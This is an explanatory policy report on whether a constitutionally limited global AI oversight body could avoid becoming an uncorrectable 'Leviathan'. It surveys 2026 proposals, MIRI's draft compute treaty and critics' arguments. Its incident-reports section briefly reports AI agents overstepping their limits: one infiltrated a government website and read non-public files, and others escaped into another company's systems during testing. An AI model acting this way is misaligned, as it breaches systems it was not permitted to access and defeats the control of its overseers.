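# Constitutionally limited global bodies for AI governance and the risk of a Leviathan regulator

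## What is a limited global AI body, and what is a Leviathan?

A global body for AI governance would be an organisation that states create by agreement, with its own organs and staff, to do a defined job concerning the most capable AI systems, such as setting safety standards, checking that developers meet them, or coordinating the computing power used in training. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission raised the possibility of an oversight body in September 2026. Opponents fear that the people running such a body would collect power until no government or company could refuse them anything. They call the result a Leviathan, a name borrowed from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Some supporters respond by proposing a *constitutionally limited* body, whose founders write down what it may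 do and what happens if it tries to do more.

As of December 2026, no global body holds binding power over frontier AI. On 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking governments to start discussing a common framework for managing AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

### A dispute over a number

Suppose states have founded such a body and given its inspectors the right to enter any data centre able to perform 10²⁶ computing operations in a month. Some years later, the director asks to inspect sites with a tenth of that capacity. She has a good reason. Developers have learned to train equally capable systems with much less computing, so sites that used to be harmless no longer are. One government agrees, but another suspects espionage, and a company that runs forty of the smaller sites objects to the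 cost. The debate about limited bodies is largely about who may refuse her request and what happens if she sends the inspectors anyway.

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *Frontier compute* means the large concentrations of specialised chips that developers need to train and run those systems. A *compute threshold* is an amount of computation above which a rule applies. Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. *Verification* means checking, by inspection, measurement or records, that a party does what it has agreed to do.

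Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and a large training run gets perhaps 40 per cent of that. A hundred thousand such chips therefore need about a month to reach 10²⁶ operations. The lower threshold the director wants, 10²⁵, would bring in sites with ten thousand chips, and many more firms and countries own ten thousand chips than own a hundred thousand.

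### Four parts of a constitutional limit

A limit on a global AI body is constitutional if it overrides the body's own decisions and the body cannot change it alone. Such a limit requires a closed list of powers, a rule for changing the list, someone independent to decide disputes about it, and a remedy when the body exceeds it.

Lawyers call the closed list *enumerated competences*. Member states keep any power the founders leave off it. The list rests on the principle of *conferral*, under which a body has only the powers its members gave it. Its value depends mostly on how it is worded. Under the wording above, the director has no power over the smaller sites until the members grant it. If the founders had written "facilities that pose serious risks", she could claim that power without the members' consent by judging that the sites pose serious risks.

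Even a tightly drafted charter leaves some room to claim powers it doesn't list. The director's lawyers might argue that a developer can split one training run among ten small sites, that inspecting large sites is pointless if the small ones are off limits, and that the power to inspect large sites must therefore include small ones. They would be appealing to *implied powers*, which are not written in the charter but which a court, or the body itself, reads into it as necessary to the task. Some are harmless, such as the power to rent an office, and a body could hardly function without any. *Competence creep*, which is less benign, is the growth of a body's powers beyond the founding list without formal amendment.

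The rule for changing the list must not give the director the final decision. Founders could require every member to ratify a new threshold, which might take years, or they could put the number in a technical annex that a majority of members can revise. The 1974 treaty on safety of life at sea falls between the two. Most of its technical amendments take effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do. A quick rule of this kind suits a fast-moving technology, but because silence counts as consent, an inattentive government can acquire obligations it never debated. A very slow rule tempts officials to reinterpret the list rather than wait a decade to amend it.

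Someone must then decide whether the director is right about her charter. A court or an arbitral panel could decide, provided that neither she nor the complaining government picks and pays the judges. If only states may bring a case, the company with forty sites must first persuade a government to take up its complaint.

The last element is the remedy. Judges who find an inspection unlawful might order the inspectors to leave and destroy what they copied, and confirm that the host state may refuse them entry without penalty. Without some consequence of this kind, the judgment is only an opinion. International courts have no police to enforce their orders, so theorists are interested in the *self-enforcing limit*, which holds because those able to resist a breach have reason to do so together. In the director's case, governments, including those that liked her idea, would jointly close their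 data centres to her.

Under a related principle, *subsidiarity*, a higher-level body uses the powers it already has only where lower levels cannot do the job adequately. If the members added the smaller sites to the list, the director would still have to show that national inspectors could not check them well enough.

### Hobbes's sovereign

Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, after years of civil war in England, and he meant the name as praise. He argued that people without a common power over them have reason to fear one another, so each agrees with every other to give the right of governing to one man or one assembly. The sovereign cannot break that agreement because he or it is not a party to it. Law is whatever the sovereign commands, so no law binds the sovereign. Hobbes left subjects very few rights against the sovereign. They may resist someone who comes to kill them, and their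 duty to obey lasts only as long as the sovereign can protect them.

*Exorcising Hobbes's Ghost*, a review of the legal scholar Daryl Levinson's book *Law for Leviathan* (2024), separates this picture into authority and coercion. Authority is the right to issue commands that others have a duty to obey, and coercion is the force to overpower those who disobey. Hobbes's sovereign needed both, but Hobbes distinguished them, and the reviewer complains that later readers blurred the two.

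Hobbes would also have objected to a four-part limit. He wrote that a judge placed over the sovereign becomes the new sovereign, who needs a judge in turn, and so on without end. Levinson's book is in part an answer to this argument. States today live under constitutional and international law, and several organs or several states share the authority behind that law and have to act together, so none of them is the last judge of everything. Levinson thinks this arrangement has two drawbacks, which he calls "law without settlement" and "law without the sword". Those who share authority are slow to agree on what the law is, and often none of them can force a state to follow it.

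The reviewer thinks Levinson is still too much of a Hobbesian, because he judges law by how well it controls people and so undervalues what authority does when no force backs it. For example, no police would enforce a ruling against the director of a limited AI body, but a government could rely on the ruling to turn her inspectors away without breaking the treaty. That would change what other governments could fairly say about the refusal.

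In this report, a *Leviathan* is a regulator that no one under it can lawfully or effectively resist. Hobbes was describing a ruler over people. The *domestic analogy* is reasoning about states as if they were people living with or without a government. Whether that analogy holds is a separate question.

### Scope, means and freedom from correction

Critics who warn of a Leviathan tend not to distinguish between three properties that a body can have separately. *Scope* is the range of matters it may act on. *Means* are what it can do to those who refuse to comply, from publishing a critical report to cutting off their supply of chips to shutting down a data centre. *Freedom from correction* is the degree to which nobody outside can reverse its decisions, replace its officers, cut its budget or take back its powers.

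A global body can have a wide scope but weak powers. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), its aim is to promote cooperation and global governance on AI for the benefit of all humanity. Yet Xinhua's Chinese-language report *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) describes the organisation as a platform for exchange that will place no unnecessary constraints on members' AI development. Its planned work consists of training, joint research, matching supply with demand, and support for the UN, and does not include inspections.

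Strong means can go with narrow scope, and even a narrow order can have wide effects, as a national example shows. In June 2026 the US government directed the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. The order covered only two products and one class of customer, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* adds that the episode raised questions about the evidence for the restriction and how anyone could review it. Those are questions about correction, which also depends on speed, because an appeal that succeeds after two years does little about an 18-day shutdown.

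A body that no one can correct need not be frightening if governments can ignore it. For example, the members of a scientific panel might choose their own successors and publish reports that no government may edit, but ministers could still ignore the panel.

Freedom from correction is also different from independence, though people easily confuse the two. A central banker may set interest rates without asking a minister, while parliament can rewrite the bank's statute. An AI inspectorate would need similar independence in its findings, or its most powerful members would dictate them. But somebody must still be able to change its powers and undo its unlawful acts.

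Hobbes's term "Leviathan" fits a body that has strong powers of coercion and that nobody can correct. Its scope need not be wide at the start, because its officials can widen it themselves. For example, a director whom no one can stop could lower the threshold for regulation from 10²⁵ operations to 10²⁴. A body with wide scope and strong powers that its members can still correct looks more like a tax authority, which is burdensome but bound by law. Such a body may still be a bad idea, and a critic may reasonably oppose it, though on different grounds.

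Members must be able to correct the body in practice as well as on paper. A charter might contain all four parts of a constitutional limit, but members might depend so heavily on the body's safety certificates, or on chips it allocates, that none would dare to invoke those limits. Anyone applying the test therefore has to examine both the charter and how much the members depend on the body.

Some critics have the opposite worry, that global AI governance will be too weak. Political scientists distinguish hard law, such as treaties and statutes, from soft law, such as declarations and codes of conduct, and *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) applies this distinction to AI. A French-led declaration on AI safety, endorsed by Canada, Japan, OpenAI and Anthropic among others, is soft law. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law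 and technology at the University of Ottawa, does not object to its content, but he expects it to fail without "teeth" and without regulators to follow up (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

### Several authorities at once

Much of the case for a limited global body rests on other institutions sharing the work of regulation, as they do in shipping. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency, adopts conventions on safety and pollution. These bind nobody until states ratify them, and states then apply them through their own law. Legal 500's *IMO Council Status* (2026) notes that Nigeria's seat on the agency's 40-member Council does not by itself make any IMO instrument part of Nigerian law. The state whose flag a ship flies certifies the ship, and the company that operates it runs its own safety system. Inspectors at foreign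 ports may board the ship and, if they find it unsafe, keep it from sailing, regardless of its certificates. In Europe and the North Atlantic, port authorities share their inspection results under a regional agreement.

Company, nation, region and world are *nested governing sites*, meaning authorities at several levels that each decide some matters within rules they share. The port inspectors illustrate *polycentric governance*, in which many decision-making centres are formally independent but take account of one another. The flag state cannot order the port to release the ship, and the port cannot rewrite the flag state's law, but each acts knowing what the other may do. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied when such arrangements work. The IMO has no ship inspectors of its own. If the founders of the AI body had copied this design, the director would have to ask national inspectorates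 to act, and some would refuse.

Polycentric governance requires more than having many authorities, since they may ignore one another. Tallberg and colleagues called the rules on AI a "regime complex", a set of overlapping arrangements with no clear centre or hierarchy. They cited a Council of Europe inventory for 2015 to 2021 that listed 154 initiatives by national authorities and 166 by international organisations. None had become the core regulator. By late 2026 a rough division of labour had appeared. Biometric Update describes the UN as the place for coordination, while standards organisations write technical requirements, governments make and enforce the obligations, and independent evaluators check compliance. It is still unclear whether an international body would get its own enforcement powers or leave enforcement to governments.

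## Which powers would it be given?

Whether a global body needs enforcement powers of its own depends on its job, and its proponents want it to do very different jobs. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, distinguishes seven models of institution by function. For judging the risk of a Leviathan, it is more useful to sort powers by what governments and companies would have to give up: information, access to their sites and systems, or the freedom to refuse. On that scale, the powers range from calling a meeting to building the world's most capable AI system and forbidding everyone else from trying to build one.

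### Meetings, assessments and standards

To *convene* states, a body needs only an agenda and a place to meet. The UN already does this for AI. It held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, and the next is in May 2027, according to Biometric Update. An informal meeting of the General Assembly, scheduled for 15 December 2026, is meant to build political support for it. Governments lose nothing by staying away, and those that attend may not achieve much. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly's 80th session, as telling a Geneva audience that agreement among 193 member states is "almost impossible".

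Convening governments is the mildest power, but it can depend on a much stronger one, the power to test AI systems. If governments promise to meet whenever a system crosses some level of capability, somebody has to measure the system, and the developer has to let them, perhaps months before release.

The UN also has a body for *scientific assessment*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. This group of 40 researchers released its first assessment on 1 July 2026, as Finlay (2026) reported in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*. Such a panel can do much of its work from published research, but developers know things about unreleased systems that they don't publish. According to Stokel-Walker, the panel warned that policymakers may get the evidence they need too late to act on it. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, complains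 that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work.

*Setting standards* requires engineers and the cooperation of the firms whose products they describe. Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, compares today's AI policy to regulating road traffic without speed limits, crash tests or an agreed definition of a car. A standard-setter doesn't need enforcement powers, because governments enforce a standard once they write it into law. This makes the power to set standards easy to underrate. If enough large markets adopt a standard, its drafters have in effect decided what companies elsewhere must do, despite having no authority over them.

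### Incident reports

Collecting *incident reports* is the first power on the scale that obliges companies to disclose things they would rather keep quiet. One incident became public only three months after it happened. In September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that an agent built by OpenAI had infiltrated a government website in June and read non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The site held health statistics, and a government review found that the agent had accessed no sensitive personal data.

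To do better, a reporting body would need a deadline, a confidential channel, a penalty for failing to report and, above all, a definition of an incident. Biometric Update notes that this intrusion, the escape of OpenAI agents into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and a similar episode at Anthropic all happened during testing, so a duty to report that covered only released products would have missed them.

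Few people object to this power in principle. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that at a Security Council meeting on 23 September, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also wanted fast and accurate reporting, and secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to warn one another.

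### Inspectors, chip registers and caps

*Verification* requires access. A mild form already exists at national level, where government institutes in Britain and the United States test frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers. Accascina asks why an assurance available to two governments should not be available to the other 191 members of the UN. A global body could offer it without any right to enter premises, since developers would bring their models to the testers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a related proposal to the Security Council when he asked for evaluation systems that let states assess frontier capabilities.

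Testing by invitation cannot detect undeclared projects. To rule those out, inspectors need the right to visit suspected sites at short notice, and they need satellite images, electricity records and informants to identify those sites. Governments would have to admit foreigners to buildings where they may also keep military secrets. Two proposals that both use the word "verification" may differ most on whether inspectors could make such visits.

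*Registering frontier compute* reduces how much inspectors have to search, because they can compare what they find with a list of all large chip clusters. The hardware is suited to registration because so few firms make it. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Only one firm, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print them. Chips already sold are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to find data centres of 10,000 top-end chips without much trouble, are unsure about 1,000, and think it may become quite difficult below 100.

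A *cap* on compute goes further. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one, so the body must know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to put the idea into treaty language, using principles from the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons.

### Permission, punishment and ownership

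A cap sets the same limit for everyone, while *approving training runs* case by case leaves more to officials' judgment. Before work starts, officials would want to see a developer's code, data and planned amount of computation, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Even if they never refuse a run, they can delay one, and in a close race a delay may hurt a firm almost as much as a refusal.

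*Sanctions* require little further information, but someone, not necessarily the body itself, has to be willing to accept the losses that come with imposing them. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members could jointly admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies met agreed safety requirements, including testing before deployment and independent audits. Jurisdictional certification is a related approach in which an international organisation certifies whole countries and its members refuse AI products from countries that are not certified.

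*Owning compute or building AI* is harder to place on the scale. CERN, the European physics laboratory, has run shared scientific facilities for seven decades and does not give orders to other laboratories. A "CERN for AI" of the sort that the policy researcher Miles Brundage advocated in 2024 could be one of the least threatening bodies if others remained free to compete with it.

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed giving one body exclusive ownership of advanced AI. Their Multinational AGI Consortium would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop it, and member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. The American Baruch Plan of 1946 proposed a similar arrangement for atomic energy. The consortium would need nearly all the powers described so far to protect its monopoly. It would also hold the most capable systems itself, so a member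 state in a dispute with it could not easily check its claims or do without its services.

### What governments asked for in 2026

The proposal backed by the most governments goes no further than verification. Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September 2026. They ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment by independent evaluators with sufficient access, and governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

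"Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors or publishing a handbook for national inspectors, and the two would need very different charters. Guterres welcomed the leaders' call, which also gives no thresholds. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports, the call creates no agency or binding tests, and governments would have to negotiate all of that.

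Counts of the signatories differ. The list of 21 September has 22 names, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. It covers 20 countries, because two of the names are Finnish and one is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. A day later Stanciuc counted 21 countries plus the Commission. The call stayed open, and by 30 October PYMNTS put the number of leaders at more than 30, the latest count published. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign in September. Donald Trump told the General Assembly that same week that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Almost all frontier AI companies are American or Chinese, so if the September signatories alone founded an institution, few of these companies would be under its members' jurisdiction.

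On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron announced the Paris appeal, a French-led declaration, at a remote meeting of governments and companies. Seven companies take part, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The developers undertake to tell others about known risks, prepare mechanisms for interrupting their models, and have evaluations cover malicious use and loss of control (Libnanews, 2026). Non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. The French presidency announced no timetable and no sanctions. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, is among the critics who find the text toothless.

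The appeal shows that developers can accept limits without anyone founding a regulator. The company that built the model also controls the switch. The common limits that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 wouldn't need a public body either. Such arrangements can't create a Leviathan in the form of an international agency, but they leave developers to judge their own compliance unless outsiders get enough access to contradict them.

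Several governments promoted their own institutions at the Paris meeting. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute and said he would put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, favoured closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could choose different ways of monitoring models. A global body with a single inspection regime would have to overcome that preference for national choice.

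Guterres went further than the Paris signatories two weeks later. At a conference in Barbados on 23 November, he called on member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). His deadline falls about six months after the Global Dialogue of May 2027. Just Security, an online forum on law and security, describes a Global Call with a more ambitious deadline, the end of 2026, which is about to pass. In it, over 300 experts and 90 organisations urged governments to agree by then on red lines for AI, meaning things no AI system may do or be used for.

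According to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, China was the first major power to formally propose a global AI institution, in July 2025. A contributor to the blog then designed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with treaty authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. States signed a treaty founding a real organisation of that name in July 2026, but the organisation plans no inspections, so its name is not evidence of support for a strong regulator.

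Some campaigners think these powers address the wrong problem. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues for prohibiting AI vastly more capable than people. Its main premise is that nobody has, or will soon have, a technical means of controlling such systems. If so, pre-release testing and export controls come too late, because they regulate who gets a system that should not exist. Anyone who expects alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people want) to catch up will see much less reason for a ban.

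A ban on superintelligence would not necessarily need less machinery than a licensing system. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so a government has to prohibit something it can observe before superintelligence appears.

### A draft treaty with numbers in it

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, chose computation as the thing to regulate in the draft agreement they published in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the premise that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Scher and colleagues offer the draft as an example for negotiators to work from and describe many of its numbers as guesses. It is still far more exact than anything governments signed in 2026.

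| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, approval on site, approved techniques only |
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Linked chips with more computing power than 16 H100s | Allowed only in declared and monitored facilities |

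Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, need roughly a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban would begin. People could therefore keep small clusters at home or in a university with little risk that somebody would use one for a prohibited run. At the same rate per chip, a site with a hundred thousand H100s would pass the ban in about three hours. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Owners could keep running these models but not substantially retrain them. The treaty's technical agency could exempt uses it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above the ban.

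A cap on computation alone would become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10²² operations, which nobody would monitor, could match one of 10²⁴ today. The draft therefore also restricts research, including work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips. To check compliance, officials might interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

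The chip register would be equally thorough. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each party would have to gather every cluster above the 16-chip limit into declared facilities and submit a list of the chips' locations, types, quantities and connections, with serial numbers where available. It would have to update the list at least every 90 days. Moving AI chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical agency's approval, and a broken chip would count as working until the agency certified its destruction. Private owners could keep their chips, but someone with a small cluster might have to send it to a monitored data centre and use it remotely.

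The draft calls all the parties together the coalition, and gives it two organs, an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts only by consensus. It adopts the budget, approves surprise inspections, and appoints and can recall the Director-General, who runs the technical body. Either member can veto the technical body's decisions. A training run in the monitored band, in Brazil for example, can proceed only if an American and a Chinese inspector are physically present and both approve it in writing.

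An earlier draft treaty, published in September 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave other states more say. Its Article III provides for a conference of all parties, which would determine overall policy, adopt the budget and elect the council. The November draft has no such conference. Scher and colleagues defend its small council on the grounds that American and Chinese participation is indispensable and that an agreement is quicker to adapt when fewer governments must consent. The council can amend the treaty by consensus of its members. Other parties may send recommendations, which the council need not adopt, and attend a review conference every three years.

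The technical body has no army. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that parties take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A state may also take these actions on its own if it has credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence, and the council reviews them afterwards. The draft requires Protective Actions to be necessary and proportionate, and a last resort except in emergencies. However, its definitions presume that any unauthorised development beyond the limits is aimed at superintelligence. A government that allowed a prohibited training run would therefore have to rebut that presumption while other states were deciding whether to strike the site.

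Leaving the treaty would give a state little protection from an overreaching council, although a right to withdraw normally protects members of an international organisation against this. Non-parties would be forbidden to have AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and parties would by default refuse to sell them any. A state that left would also lose access to the dispute procedure, and Protective Actions could still target it. The council could even limit the world's annual chip production so that a departing state would need longer to build a dangerous system.

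### One training run under different rules

The proposals now look like this, roughly in order of strength:

| Proposal | Strongest power it involves | Who would use it |
|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel, already at work | Assessment | 40 researchers |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, as signed | Training and joint research | Member states |
| Paris appeal | Testing and interruption of models | Mostly the companies |
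| Guterres's framework | Independent oversight, in a form still open | Undecided |
| Støre–Stubb call | Verification, in a form still open | A possible new institution |
| The design on Völkerrechtsblog | Monitoring of compliance | A treaty organisation |
| LaForge and Orr's plan | Exclusion from markets | Middle powers acting together |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Approval of training runs, with force as a last resort | The United States and China, with other parties assisting |
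| Multinational AGI Consortium | Exclusive development of advanced AI | The consortium |

Suppose a Norwegian company wants to do a training run of 10²⁵ operations. The World AI Cooperation Organization might offer its engineers a course. If the company had joined the Paris appeal, it would have to provide a way to interrupt the model, and its non-sensitive test results would go into a directory. The kind of institution Støre and Stubb imagine might check those tests, or convene governments if the finished model crossed a threshold that has yet to be set. Under the MIRI draft, even a run a tenth as large would be illegal, and the Norwegian government would have to stop the company or expect others to do so. The consortium would not let the company work at the frontier.

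The proposals also differ in whether they limit the body's powers. Støre and Stubb's text sets no limits, which is understandable because it only asks governments to explore an idea. Guterres wants the oversight to be independent, which affects who controls the overseers but does not limit their powers. The World AI Cooperation Organization has few powers that would need limiting.

Scher and colleagues propose the strongest powers of any detailed draft, but also the most limits on their use. Inspectors may not carry storage devices or data out of a training facility. No country has to accept more than 20 surprise inspections a year unless the council changes the number. A state may not use a Protective Action to annex territory or change a regime, and it must publicly state the conditions under which it will stop. If the Director-General lowers a compute threshold because waiting would be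 dangerous, the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

The draft does less well when measured against the four parts of a constitutional limit. Its list of powers is long but not closed, since the technical body can propose new definitions of restricted research and the council can let them stand. There is no independent court, and disputes go to the council. Council decisions require consensus, so a finding against the United States or China would apparently need the accused government's own vote. Either of those two governments could block the Director-General's decisions, and together they could dismiss her. A third government that thought she had exceeded her powers could take its complaint only to them.

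## Why do critics expect it to become too powerful?

A supporter of MIRI's draft treaty might call its lack of an independent court bad drafting and ask for one. Many critics think a court would not help for long, because stopping a technology everywhere takes powers that nobody can afterwards take back. They rarely set out the whole argument in one place. Assembled from several of them, it has five steps:

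1. Enforcement must be worldwide, because a single country that stays outside can build what the others have given up.
2. Worldwide enforcement needs surveillance, and more of it as dangerous AI becomes cheaper to build.
3. Fear of catastrophe justifies each extension of the body's powers, since nobody can prove that the danger has passed.
4. Once the body covers the world, no outside rival remains to expose its failures or shelter people who disagree with it.
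5. An error, whether about AI or about who should be in charge, therefore becomes permanent.

Few critics need all five steps, and they don't all fear the same outcome.

### One country outside is enough

Matthew Barnett defended the first two steps in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), written for a debate on pausing AI development hosted by the non-profit Center for Effective Altruism. He begins with tax havens, which have survived governments' repeated attempts to close them because any country that cuts its tax rate attracts other countries' capital. Barnett expects AI to reward a country that defects much more. A country that built advanced AI while the rest held back might be richer than all of them combined within a decade. He concludes that a very long ban would probably need a world government, and that creating one might mean war with countries that refused to join.

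Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who argued against any pause in the same debate, also thinks that enforcing one would very likely require a global government. In *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, the economist Robin Hanson (2026) takes nearly the same view even of rules milder than a pause. He argues that many nations will soon be able to afford powerful AI, so a regulator would need authority over all of them. He notes that states have so far mostly given global regulators the power to scold or nudge countries, but not to force them to comply.

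A ban would require surveillance because it would have to cover ever smaller computers. Barnett thinks that training human-level AI could eventually take only about 10²⁴ operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023, and that the finished system might run on a device people keep at home. Controlling chips would not be enough, because much progress comes from better methods, which researchers find in small experiments and publish. A government determined to stop that progress would have to restrict "what is ordinarily considered free speech". Two years later, Scher and colleagues took a step in this direction by including limits on research in MIRI's draft.

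Barnett illustrates where this could end by quoting the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a world in which everybody must wear a "freedom tag", a collar fitted with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings in real time, and an officer reviews whatever looks suspicious. Bostrom was describing how a world government might stop people from using a cheap technology that could destroy civilisation.

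Barnett admits that his conclusion is uncertain because it depends on how well governments can cooperate. It also depends on what the regulator is asked to do. A director whose inspectors visit sites capable of 10²⁶ operations a month only has to monitor very large buildings. She needs the collars only if she must ensure that nobody anywhere ever trains a dangerous system.

Some people therefore want to regulate only the most powerful systems at any given time and release older ones from the rules. Hanson doubts that this would keep the number of regulated firms small. If the regulator holds the leaders back, others catch up, and more and more firms reach the level at which the rules apply.

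### Fear as a reason for the next power

Hanson dislikes the word "pause" because it suggests that somebody will soon find a reliable way to control AI, after which the rules can lapse. He sees little reason to expect that. If regulation lasts as long as regulators express concern, it could last a very long time. He also argues that agencies tend to widen their scope even when the technology and public opinion stay the same, and that no clear line separates AI from other software, so an AI regulator could end up supervising most of the world's computing. In *This Time Is Always Different* (Hanson, 2026), he considers a committee that would hold a technology back until it judged the change to be good, and then allow it. He says the world has not yet seen such a committee, and that committees with the power to block have typically kept blocking.

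Barnett likewise expects governments to extend a temporary ban by default, since nobody knows how to prove an AI system safe. He cites Germany, which suspended nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and then made the suspension part of a plan to close every plant. He also cites a 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground, which became a treaty in 1963. Barnett lists moratoriums that ended quickly too, including the 1974 halt to recombinant DNA research and the 2014 halt to experiments that make viruses more dangerous. He put the chance that society will restrict advanced AI for more than ten extra years under rules with no expiry date at between 10 and 50 per cent.

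None of those bans led to a dictatorship. They are decent evidence that restrictions can outlast the plans of the people who introduced them, but the third step also requires frightened people to accept new kinds of power. Barnett's best example is the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had been a pacifist in the First World War. Between 1945 and 1948 he argued for threatening Moscow with a nuclear strike unless it accepted a world government, because he thought nuclear annihilation would otherwise follow. It didn't, and Russell later changed his mind.

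The economist Bryan Caplan described a general version of this worry in his book chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008). In a passage he reposted on the economics site Econlib (2008), he describes a "particularly scary scenario" in which exaggerated fears of doomsday become the argument for a world government, which then turns totalitarian. He thinks the history of totalitarianism shows that people underrate moderation and inaction, since many problems that seemed intolerable in the twentieth century were less harmful than the cures governments tried.

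Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, has put a similar idea in religious terms. According to press reports, his closed lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025 described an Antichrist who wins power by talking constantly about catastrophe and promising peace and safety, and who rules through a one-world state. Thiel named the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as examples of the type. Without the theology, his account contains little beyond the third step. Russell's example shows that fear can lead a clever person to advocate world government, but no government took his advice, so it doesn't show that fear can lead governments to accept one.

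### When nobody is outside

Caplan is mainly concerned with the last two steps. In excerpts from the chapter on Econlib (2005), he points out that the worst regimes of the twentieth century did not last long. Hitler's regime lost a war after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky.

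Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime lasts only if each leader's successor is equally committed, which is hard to arrange while freer countries exist. A regime that shuts out the world falls behind its rivals, and one that keeps up has to expose its future leaders to foreign ideas that weaken their faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals, so it could shut out alternative ideas without falling behind. He therefore considers movement towards world government the great political danger.

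The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* makes the same point about ordinary people. Those harmed by a national government can "vote with their feet" and leave, but nobody could leave a world government. An AI regulator would restrict people less than a world government would. If the director's rules covered every country, an engineer who thought them foolish could still emigrate, but he would have nowhere to build a system that might prove her wrong.

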